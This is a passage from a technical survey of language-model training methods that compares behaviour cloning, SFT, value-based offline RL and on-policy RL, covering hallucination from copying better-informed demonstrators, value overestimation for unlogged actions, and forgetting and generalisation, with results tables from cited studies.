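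Ortega and colleagues solve this by treating the model's actions as interventions. The model can learn something about which server is faulty from seeing a technician choose A, but not from choosing A itself. After acting, it should update its beliefs only on the response, such as a message that the system is still down.

DAgger trains the clone on the technician's labels for situations the clone itself reaches. If the clone restarts A at random, B turns out to be the faulty server half the time, and the technician's label after the failure is to restart B. The clone learns from these labels that its own first choice is not evidence about which server is faulty. Ordinary SFT on more of the technician's records would only strengthen the false connection between the first choice and the fault.

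An exact clone writes "restarted A, fault cleared" exactly as often as the technician did, so examining the text alone reveals no error. But what the clone writes no longer depends on the state of the actual servers. Foster and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this case, because it assumes that the learner sees the same state as the expert, and here the reward depends on a fact that the clone never saw.

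Offline RL can make the same mistake. Every restart in the technician's log succeeded, so a learner trained on the log may predict that restarting either A or B always earns full reward. Without the technician's information, the learner would succeed only half the time with either.

### Copying a demonstrator who knew more

Hidden knowledge can also explain some hallucinations. Suppose demonstrators answer questions about when people were born, and they know or look up every answer. They always give a year and never write "I don't know". The model can learn both the particular dates in the training data and the habit of answering such questions with a year.

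Suppose a user asks what year someone was born, and the model never learned the date. The person's name and occupation suggest 50 equally plausible years. Because the model was trained to imitate its demonstrators, it gives each year a probability of 2%, picks one, and states it in their confident style, so it is wrong 98% of the time. Moving half of its probability to "I don't know" would have raised its SFT loss on such questions by about 0.69, because the demonstrators never wrote that.

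RL with a suitable grader could teach a different habit. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1 and "I don't know" scores 0, guessing among the 50 years scores −0.96 on average. RL on the model's own answers would therefore favour "I don't know" here, but favour answering where the model is usually right. SFT can teach this too, but only if developers first find out which questions the model can answer and write the demonstrations to match. If they write "I don't know" after questions it could have answered, they train it to withhold correct answers.

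This fault differs from compounding error because it can appear in the first token of an answer. Remedies that change only where the prefixes come from also don't fix it. In DAgger, an expert who knows the date will label the first token of the year with the correct digit, but that label doesn't help the model with the next unfamiliar name. On-policy distillation has the same limitation if the teacher has information that the student cannot infer.

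Once a model has guessed, both faults can act together. After writing a birth year of 1931, it may add that the person was 14 when the Second World War ended, because demonstrators who wrote a year then wrote things consistent with it. *Reliability Scales Inversely* cites earlier work on models that commit to a false claim and then defend it, even though they can recognise the claim as false in isolation.

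*From Architecture to Output* (2026) tested this by replacing a factual claim a model had already made and letting it continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, so the earlier claim affected what followed. But whether the replacement was true made no detectable difference, with 54.6% of continuations free of errors in one condition and 60.8% in the other. When asked about the relevant facts separately, the models almost never answered correctly. They never corrected themselves in the 111 original answers.

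For these questions, missing knowledge seems to be the main cause, and the commitment adds to the damage. Under the study's strictest rule, an error counted as caused by commitment only if replacing the fact corrected the answer and the model could also state the correct fact in isolation. One error in 111 met that standard.

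## Overestimated values for actions missing from the data

Compounding errors appear when a deployed model reaches prefixes unlike its training data. Value-based offline RL also has a problem during training. Q-learning's update uses the value of the best action in the next state, so it requires an estimate for every action in that state. Some of those actions aren't in the log, so no logged reward can correct their estimates.

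Levine and colleagues attribute this overestimation to unfamiliar actions rather than unfamiliar states. Every state used in an update comes from the log, but training also evaluates actions missing from the log and uses the highest estimate it finds.

### The maximum selects the luckiest error

For example, a state might have six possible actions, only one of which appears in the log. The logged action is worth 0.5 and the other five are worth 0. A network estimates the values of those five from similar cases as 0.3, −0.4, 0.8, −0.1 and −0.6. The errors average zero, but the update uses the largest estimate, which is 0.8.

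The error then affects the previous step. Suppose an agent can either continue to this state or stop and collect 0.6. Stopping is better, because continuing is worth at most 0.5. After the update, continuing has an estimated value of 0.8, so the agent continues, takes the overestimated action and earns 0.

An agent that could collect new data would see the reward of 0 and lower its estimate of 0.8, but with a fixed dataset, nothing corrects the estimate. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) points out that overestimates can even be useful online, because they lead the agent to try unfamiliar actions.

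The largest error grows with the number of actions. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, its average size is:

| Unlogged actions | Average largest error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 18 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 |

Atari games have at most 18 actions, while the three vision-language models in *VLM Q-Learning* (Grigsby, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) have vocabularies of 32,015 to 257,216 tokens. The largest error among that many tokens averages about 4.1 to 4.6 standard deviations. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the token with the highest estimate among 100,000 equally good ones is overestimated by 0.44 on average.

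A log of text usually contains only one continuation of a long prefix, and no outcome for any other token, which is a greater difficulty than the size of the vocabulary. Going from 18 actions to 100,000 multiplies the largest error by only about 2.4, and the real figure is probably lower because a network makes similar errors for similar tokens. With a correlation of 0.9 between all the errors, the largest error falls from 4.4 standard deviations to 1.4.

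Errors can also add up from token to token. Suppose the network's guesses for unlogged tokens scatter around its estimate for the logged one, again with a typical error of 0.1. Each update passes back a value that is 0.44 too high, and the guesses for the previous token scatter around that higher value. Ten tokens earlier, the estimate is 4.4 too high, although the highest possible reward is 1.

More data may not fix the overestimation. Levine and colleagues show results for a simulated running robot trained on fixed datasets of different sizes. The reward first rose and then fell sharply as training continued, and larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall. This distinguishes the problem from ordinary overfitting, which more data usually reduces.

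### Learning from another agent's experience

Fujimoto and colleagues called the problem extrapolation error and tested it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, an algorithm in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their values. An offline agent learned from three kinds of recordings:

- a million varied steps, which another agent had collected with a lot of random noise in its actions
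- the same data that another agent was collecting and learning from at that moment
- a million steps from a fully trained expert.

In all three tests, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data, and its value estimates became unstable or diverged. The result on expert data is the most informative, because behaviour cloning works best on such data. There, the offline agent overestimated the values of actions that the expert would not have taken, so it soon began to take them, and it failed to learn the task.

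In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) examined the causes with pairs of agents on 57 Atari games. In each pair, an active agent played the game and learned by a form of Q-learning. A passive agent with the same architecture but different starting weights trained on the same batches in the same order. The passive agents generally failed to learn adequately. After 100 million steps, the two agents in a pair preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average.

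Overestimation was only part of the reason the passive agents failed. They strongly overestimated some values in about 12 of the 57 games. Computing the passive agent's targets with the active agent's value network removed the extra overestimation, but the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games.

In another test, the researchers froze a trained agent, made an exact copy, and trained the copy on new data from the frozen original. The copy quickly got worse. The same happened when the copy learned only to predict the returns that followed logged actions, with no maximum in its targets. Such an agent still takes the action with the highest estimate when it plays, so one overestimated action can change its behaviour. Taking the maximum can therefore do harm both in training and in use.

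When 10% to 20% of the training data came from the passive agent's own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. The networks were small and started from random weights, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a pretrained language model.

### Staying near the log, or distrusting the estimates

One group of remedies, called policy constraints, keeps the learned policy close to the logged actions. Fujimoto and colleagues trained a separate network to propose actions like those in the data, and let the value network choose among slightly adjusted versions of these proposals. They proved that, in deterministic environments with finitely many states, a constrained form of Q-learning does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the data. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), a version of this method did best on Atari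 data from a single policy, while the earlier methods did worse than that policy.

The kind of constraint matters. Suppose 90% of logged answers to the multiplication question are "54" and 10% are "56", with values of 0 and 1. If the only rule is to choose an answer that appears in the log, the best policy always writes "56". A KL penalty instead leads to

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha},$$

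where $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 1$, the new policy writes "56" only 23% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it does so 94% of the time, but it also relies more on the value estimates. Levine and colleagues note that researchers can train such a policy by supervised learning, with a weight of $e^{Q/\alpha}$ on each logged action. For a language model, this is SFT with weights from a critic.

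Another approach makes the values pessimistic. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a penalty to the ordinary loss at each logged state. In a common form the penalty is

$$\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - Q(s, a_{\text{logged}}).$$

If we treat the values as logits, this penalty is exactly the SFT loss for one token. In the example with six actions, a step of size 0.5 on the penalty lowers the lucky estimate from 0.8 to 0.65 and raises the logged action's estimate from 0.5 to 0.89. The rest of the loss then moves the logged action's estimate back towards 0.5, because the data contain its outcome, but nothing raises the estimates for the unlogged actions again.

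The pessimism penalty also lowers the estimated value of an unlogged action that really is better. Levine and colleagues suggest that too much pessimism may be one of the main obstacles to better results. One could instead train several networks and distrust estimates on which they disagree, but in practice it is hard to make the amount of disagreement match the size of the error.

Implicit Q-learning, which *VerifierQ* (2024) applies to language models, fits a state's value to the logged actions instead of taking a maximum over all actions, so it needs no estimates for actions missing from the data. The fit uses a squared error that weights underestimates more heavily than overestimates, which moves the value toward that of the best logged action. If half the logged actions are worth 1, half are worth 0, and underestimates get nine times the weight, the fitted value is 0.9.

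Changing the training targets alone doesn't make the final policy safe. In one of the two approaches that *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes, the value network learns directly from logged returns. The policy gives each token a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the token's estimated value and $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy favours high values. An unlogged token with an overestimated value can therefore still get the highest probability, as in the Atari experiments.

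### What SFT escapes and what it shares

SFT avoids this problem because it never estimates the value of an unlogged action. Its loss also lowers the logit of every unlogged token at each training prefix, whereas ordinary Q-learning does not push down the overestimated values of unlogged actions in this way. However, SFT lowers the logits of excellent alternatives too, so training with it gives up the chance to find something better than the demonstrator's choice.

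SFT and value-based offline RL still share the problems that come from a fixed dataset. Both may handle unfamiliar prefixes badly when deployed. Neither can learn a solution method that the data contain no trace of, and neither gets new data that would reveal its mistakes.

The drift away from familiar prefixes can be worse with offline RL than with SFT. SFT trains the model to reproduce the logged behaviour, so a perfect SFT model would stay on familiar prefixes. Offline RL trains the model to do better than the log, which requires it to behave differently. A policy constraint limits this drift but also limits how much the model can improve.

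### When values are worth the trouble

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare guarantees for the two methods on tasks where the total reward is at most 1. Their measure of data quality, $C^*$, is the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes some action in some state and how often that pair occurs in the data. It equals 1 if the best policy produced the data. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the reward lost compared with the best policy is at most

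$$\text{cloning: } \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|S|H}{N}, \qquad \text{offline RL: } \sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|S|H}{N}.$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states, $H$ is the effective length of the task and $N$ is the number of logged steps.

With perfect data, cloning has the better guarantee, and no offline method can improve on it in the worst case. With imperfect data, the first term in cloning's bound stays the same as the amount of data grows, while both terms in offline RL's bound shrink. Cloning's bound also depends less on task length than it appears to, because $N$ counts single steps, so $H/N$ is roughly 1 divided by the number of complete demonstrations. This agrees with the finding by Foster and colleagues that longer tasks need not be harder to clone.

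Offline RL can also have an advantage on nearly perfect data if the exact action matters in only a few states. A robot can approach an object in many ways, but it has to close its gripper correctly. Offline RL can use rewards to learn which actions are good enough in the other states, while cloning is still trained to copy the expert's exact choices there. The same may be true of written solutions, since many phrasings work and a few steps determine the result.

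Kumar and colleagues tested this with CQL on simulated robots. The datasets were equal in size. The "noisy" data came from a less reliable expert and included failed attempts. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Untuned CQL, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
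| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

Much of the gain came from the data. Switching tuned CQL from expert to noisy data added 41 to 62 points, probably because the noisy data cover more situations and contain both failures and successes. Tuning also mattered, since untuned CQL beat cloning on only one of these tasks. Even with tuning, CQL did worse than cloning at opening a door with a robot hand (79.1% against 86.3%) and never solved a large maze from ordinary expert data.

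Other comparisons of imitation learning and offline RL have also had mixed results. In *From Imitation to Optimization* (2025), driving policies trained by behavior cloning failed in most of 1,000 unseen traffic scenarios, and CQL did better with the same data and network architecture. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026), imitation guided by written feedback matched or beat CQL and other offline RL methods on robot tasks. The offline RL methods received that feedback only as numerical rewards, which may have left out useful detail.

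### Tests on language models

The evidence for learning values has been weaker with language models. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, cite earlier dialogue experiments in which offline RL did not reliably beat SFT, and suggest two reasons. Value learning fits targets that change during training, which becomes unstable in large networks. It also usually adds a randomly initialized output layer, which discards the next-token probabilities the model learned in pretraining.

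The method uses a weighted SFT loss to train those probabilities to serve as value estimates. Under ideal conditions, the estimate for a token lies between its true value and that value multiplied by the token's share of the data. A token worth 1 that appears 10% of the time gets an estimate between 0.1 and 1, so its value may be underestimated but not overestimated.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a theoretical analysis, concludes that policy gradients and Q-learning beat SFT at planning mainly through exploration. A fixed dataset rules out exploration, which is a reason to expect offline RL to have a smaller advantage over SFT.

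Better critics may change this. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B write 32 answers to each of many mathematics problems. They trained critics on this fixed dataset to predict, partway through an answer, whether it would be correct. An ordinary critic received only the problem and the partial answer, while the new critic also received other answers to the same problem, with their scores.

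To measure each critic's accuracy, the researchers had the model continue from the same point eight times and compared its success rate with the critic's prediction. In the middle third of answers, the ordinary critic had a mean squared error of 0.29. Always predicting a 50% chance would have done better, because its squared error cannot exceed 0.25. The new critic's error was 0.12.

They then trained the model with PPO on 1,024 of its own answers, using each critic in two ways. In the first, each token's credit came mostly from the final reward, and in the second, it came only from the change in the critic's prediction. The table gives accuracy in percent.

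| Training | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.48 | 72.35 |
| SFT on successful answers, including all the offline data | 13.02 | 72.45 |
| GRPO | 18.96 | 79.60 |
| Ordinary critic, credit mostly from the reward | 17.29 | 78.90 |
| Ordinary critic, credit only from the critic | 11.46 | 71.50 |
| New critic, credit mostly from the reward | 16.56 | 79.75 |
| New critic, credit only from the critic | 29.27 | 84.65 |

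The ordinary critic hurt performance when training relied on it completely. Training with the new critic gave the best results on both tests and gained much more from the offline data than filtered SFT did. But the experiment doesn't solve the problem of unlogged actions, because the critic evaluated only text that the model had written, and training never searched the vocabulary for the token with the highest estimated value. The evidence also comes from one small model on mathematics.

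Other recent methods also use values or credits to decide how much each logged action should count. Grigsby and colleagues add a critic to a model and drop from the SFT loss any token that the critic predicts will make the result worse. *AgentBrew* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to useful actions in unfiltered recordings of agents using software tools, which recovers useful steps that filtering would have discarded. These losses use only logged tokens as targets, so they cannot train the model towards an overestimated token that is missing from the data. Errors in the critic can still give logged tokens the wrong weight.

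### Which shifts each method suffers

The table covers the basic form of each method, without new data during training.

| Shift | Behaviour cloning | SFT | Value-based offline RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use involves situations that the data do not cover | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The learner's own mistakes lead to states outside the data | Yes | Yes | Yes, and deliberate departures from the log can add to it |
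| Training relies on estimates for unlogged actions | No | No | Yes, unless the method considers only logged actions |
| Overestimates spread to earlier steps | No | No | Yes, if targets use later estimates |
| Logged outcomes are an unrepresentative sample of what an action can lead to | No, because it does not predict outcomes | No, for the same reason | Yes, if outcomes are random |
| The demonstrator knew something that the learner cannot observe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
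| No new data reveal mistakes | Yes | Yes, although the model could easily write new answers for a grader to check | Yes |

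## Forgetting and generalisation when training data come from elsewhere or from the model itself

On-policy RL differs from SFT in that it uses a reward and trains the model on data the model generates itself. Calling SFT "off-policy" is very informative if the source of the data explains why the two methods produce different models, but it leaves out the main difference if the reward explains it. Experiments on forgetting, where training on one task makes a model worse at others, mostly point to the source of the data. The reward seems to explain more of the difference in experiments on how well a model learns the new task.

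### Two routes to a correct answer

Suppose a model answers a prompt with A 50% of the time, B 40% of the time and C 10% of the time. A is wrong, while B and C are both right. The training file gives C as the answer. SFT raises the probability of C until the model writes little else, even though B was also right. RL with a reward of 1 for either right answer does not reward C more than B. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio of B to C, the model ends up writing B 80% of the time and C 20% of the time.

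Both models are now always right, but the KL divergence of the new model from the old one is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ after RL and $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ after SFT. The smallest possible divergence for a model that is always right is the negative logarithm of the original success rate, which here is 0.69. On the usual account, this is why RL does less damage to performance on other tasks. SFT pulls the model towards text from another source, while RL changes how often the model gives the answers it already produces. Because all prompts share the same weights, a larger change on one task is more likely to disturb others.

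Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove a version of this for problems with one action and rewards of 0 or 1. Policy gradients converge on the policy closest to the starting point among the always-correct policies that the model can represent. The proof assumes that each round fits the filtered answers almost exactly, and that the set of possible policies has a regular shape that neural networks generally lack. Small steps applied directly to the logits give a slightly different result. In the example, B's logit at first rises four times as fast as C's, so by the time the model is right 99% of the time, it writes B about 96% of the time and C about 3%. Its divergence is then 0.76, still a third of SFT's.

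### Forward and reverse KL

The forward KL divergence that SFT minimises averages over the demonstrators' answers. The reverse KL averages over the model's own:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, p) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}.$$

Leaving out a good answer now costs little, but writing something that $p$ almost never contains costs a lot. Suppose 49.5% of demonstrators solve a problem with algebra, 49.5% use a diagram, and 1% mix the two into nonsense. A model too simple to match this distribution has to choose between two imperfect ones:

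| Model | Algebra | Nonsense | Diagram | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Concentrated | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for the spread-out model, which writes nonsense a third of the time, while reverse KL is lower for the concentrated model, which almost never uses a diagram. Researchers call reverse KL mode-seeking because minimising it tends to make a model settle on one peak, or mode, of the distribution.

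RL with a KL penalty minimises a reverse KL. As Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, explain, for a starting model $\pi_0$ and a penalty of strength $\beta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_0) = -\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \| \pi^*) + \text{constant}, \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

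This seems to wrongly predict that a mode-seeking method will shift probability to the new task and lose old skills, while SFT will keep probability on both.

Chen and colleagues resolved the puzzle with a simulation on a number line. The ideal policy had a large peak at −3 for old skills and a smaller one at 3.5 for the new task. When the trained policy was a single bell curve that started near the old peak, training with SFT's forward KL caused less forgetting than training with reverse KL. Once overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL.

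The result changed when the policy had a second bell curve, starting at 0.5. Reverse KL moved this second curve to the new task and left the first largely intact. With forward KL, the policy lost 0.12 of the old overlap at a high learning rate and failed to learn the new task at a low one. When the new task was further from the second curve, the policy began to forget under reverse KL too. So RL's protection against forgetting depends on the model already giving some probability to answers near the right ones.

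However, the direction of the divergence can't be the whole explanation. The identity above requires a KL penalty, yet removing the penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. A policy-gradient step with rewards of 0 and 1 is also a step on a *forward* KL whose target is the model's own answers with the failures removed. Unlike SFT's target, which is fixed by the demonstrations, this target changes as the model changes.

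### How much each method forgets

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with SFT in some runs and GRPO in others. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT answers came from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, and the researchers kept only those with a correct final answer. GRPO used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, without a KL penalty. They then compared the runs with the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and scores on unrelated benchmarks.

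The language models' scores on the unrelated benchmarks hardly changed as they learned with RL, but fell as the new skill improved with SFT. In mathematics, even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp drop in those scores. SFT on chemistry had the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Both methods had access to a check on correctness in mathematics and chemistry, so access to such a check does not explain the difference between them.

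To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small test that they could run hundreds of times. A network saw a handwritten digit and had to name any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of an 8. In one SFT set-up, every even digit had the label 0 and every odd digit the label 1, whereas RL rewarded any correct answer. They measured forgetting by testing the network on pictures of clothing, which it had learned to classify beforehand.

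In the small test, the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across SFT and RL. The size of the weight changes explained at most 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%. The best predictor was the divergence with the original model as its first argument. The theorem about policy gradients uses the opposite order, which explained almost as much in the small test, at 93%.

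SFT forgot less than RL when its labels came from the distribution closest to the original model among those that are always correct. SFT on data from an RL-trained network also matched RL's trade-off. The harm therefore depends on how far the data move the model from where it started, not on their source. Whether data are off-policy is only a rough guide to that distance.

### Fresh data without penalties for failure

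GRPO trains on the model's own answers and lowers the probability of incorrect ones, and either feature could protect against forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two features on the chemistry task. Their comparison included SimPO, which trains on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, here written by other models.

| Method | Who writes the answers | Does it penalise failures? | Forgetting |
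|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The current model | Yes | Low |
| REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | The current model | No | Low |
| SFT | Another model | No | High |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes | High |

How much the model forgot depended on where the answers came from. The second method is the same as SFT on the model's own correct answers, refreshed at every step, so its result supports the view that "off-policy" is the important part of the usual description of SFT. The result does not show that RL would work without a reward, because the method still used the reward to select which answers to keep.

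Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They tested it on the other tasks and on mathematics and safety benchmarks. The SFT data were correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table gives the gain on the trained task, followed by the average drop on the others, in percentage points, with improvements shown as negative drops.

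| Model and task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

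REINFORCE often learned less than SFT, which might account for some of its low forgetting. But on Countdown, GRPO gained more than twice as much as SFT and forgot nothing, so learning less can't be the explanation there.

The researchers also ran SFT on correct answers that the starting model had written, and the model was still prone to severe forgetting. A likely reason is that RL's average update shrinks as the model becomes reliably correct, while SFT on a fixed set of answers keeps training the model towards the same wording. When the researchers had the model write a new set of answers at the start of each epoch (a full pass through the prompts), forgetting was mild or absent. The two Qwen models tested this way learned the new task at least as well as with ordinary SFT.

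These results favour the strict meaning of on-policy, in which a dataset stops being on-policy once training has changed the model. They also suggest that data from a slightly earlier version of the model can still protect against forgetting.

Chen and colleagues found less support for KL divergence as a universal predictor of forgetting. The correlation between the two was 0.52 in their runs on the smaller models. On general knowledge, Qwen 1.5B lost 14.0 points on other tasks after training on its own answers, with a divergence of 3.0, but only 11.9 points after training on the larger model's answers, with a divergence of 9.2. Divergences on Countdown ran into the hundreds, so pooling the tasks may have weakened the correlation, but that doesn't explain why the model forgot more with the smaller divergence within a single task.

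### Does SFT memorise while RL generalises?

Keeping old skills is different from applying new ones in unfamiliar conditions. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested how well Llama-3.2-Vision-11B applied new skills when the rules of two tasks changed. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use directions such as "left" and "slightly right". The prompt stated the rule each time.

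The researchers first trained the model with some SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. The table gives results in percent under the changed conditions.

| Change at test time | Shared checkpoint | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, cards shown as pictures | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
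| Directions, scenes described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Directions, scenes shown as pictures | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Red cards instead of black | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Other cities instead of New York | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

The effect is consistent in direction but varies greatly in size. The RL model still failed most card games with new values. The SFT model's drop from 80.8% to 1.3% suggests that it kept using the training rule whatever the prompt said. That would be a narrower fault than a general inability to learn principles.

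The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the data's source, because the RL model had not only its own rollouts but also a reward and several attempts at each problem, with feedback from a checking program in between. For the same computation, RL on the card game improved results under the new values by 0.48 points with one checking step, 2.15 with three, 2.99 with five and 5.99 with ten, so fresh data alone did little here. Chu and colleagues also found that RL failed without the initial SFT, because the base model's answers were too rambling to reward, and that RL could not restore generalisation after too much SFT.

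Later work disputes the claim in the title, including *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin and co-workers, 2025). *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of vision-language models, accepts that RL usually generalises better, but examines whether the training data explain the difference and tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT data. It also cites evidence that relatively small models can reason better after SFT on a stronger model's answers than after RL.

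The effect of training on another model's outputs also depends on the starting model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to mathematics problems. The base model's average on two general reasoning tests rose from 48.28 to 52.10. The instruct version, which had already been through SFT and RL, fell from 61.80 to 59.93 after the same kind of training. Training on outside text can add skills that a base model lacks, but it can also overwrite behaviour learned in earlier training.

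### A supervised signal on the student's own prefixes

On-policy distillation, in which a teacher guides the student on the student's own prefixes, changes the source of the data without adding a reward.

Nie tested this with Qwen3-0.6B-Base on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured forgetting with part of MMLU and with TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Nie trained two teachers, one with a mild SFT run and the other with a deliberately harsh run of five passes through the data at a high learning rate. Scores are in percent, and the last column measures how far each model's text has drifted from the base model's.

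| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 44.8 | 30.0 | 43.6 | – |
| Mild SFT | 51.2 | 29.5 | 44.4 | 0.00956 |
| Harsh SFT | 42.0 | 24.5 | 36.4 | 0.01093 |
| Student of the mild SFT model | 51.2 | 29.0 | 43.4 | 0.01470 |
| Student of the harsh SFT model | 46.6 | 27.5 | 43.0 | 0.01092 |
| On-policy RL | 47.2 | 29.0 | 44.2 | 0.01098 |

The student of the harsh SFT model beat its teacher on all three tests. Nie argues that a teacher can provide good local guidance even if its own answers often go wrong, so a student that generates its own prefixes need not inherit all of the teacher's failures.

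That is plausible, but the study has no control student trained on complete answers from the same damaged teacher, with everything else unchanged. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the student did better simply because its training changed it less. Its lead over the base model on GSM8K is also only 1.8 points, and the standard error of a single score would be about 1.4 points even on all 1,319 test questions.

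Mild SFT tied for the highest GSM8K score, four points above on-policy RL, with almost no forgetting. This suggests that a model can train on off-policy data with little forgetting if the training is gentle enough.

The drift measure did not predict forgetting. The harsh SFT model and its student had nearly identical drift, yet the SFT model kept 83% of its scores on the other two tests and its student kept 95%. The student with the most drift kept 98%. Nie used simple word features to measure drift, so this result does not directly contradict the findings about KL divergence.

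Training on the student's own prefixes was not sufficient either. When the teacher supplied only its next-token probabilities, the student's GSM8K score fell to 4.0%. In the successful version, the teacher wrote short continuations, which the student learned with the ordinary SFT loss. Nie suggests that next-token probabilities are too weak a signal to teach a model how to finish a solution, but did not test this separately. Both versions used the student's prefixes and differed only in the teacher's signal, so whether the prefixes are on-policy can't be the only factor that matters.

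### Why sampling helps when it adds no information

RL from human feedback trains a reward model on people's preferences between pairs of answers, then uses it to score new answers. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why this works better than training directly on the pairs. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs did, and answers sampled from the model being fine-tuned add none.

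They first prove that fitting a separate reward model should make no difference under ideal conditions. Suppose people prefer answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_1) - r(y_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. One method fits a separate reward model $r$, then finds the policy that maximises this reward plus a bonus for varied output. The other uses the policy's own log-probability as $r$ and fits the policy directly. Both methods arrive at the same policies if they can express the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum.

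Practice looks different in a later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, which reports how often GPT-4o preferred a model's summaries to human ones. All the preference training used the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss, which raises the probability of the preferred answer in a pair relative to the other. The online versions sampled 25 summaries per prompt and paired the one the reward model scored highest with the one it scored lowest. The two models have 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters.

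| Training | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO on the original pairs | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations. Longer training did not explain the result, because the two methods took the same number of steps, and a second pass over the original pairs raised the smaller model's score only to 52.2. Extra samples also did not seem to make the optimisation easier, since nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped.

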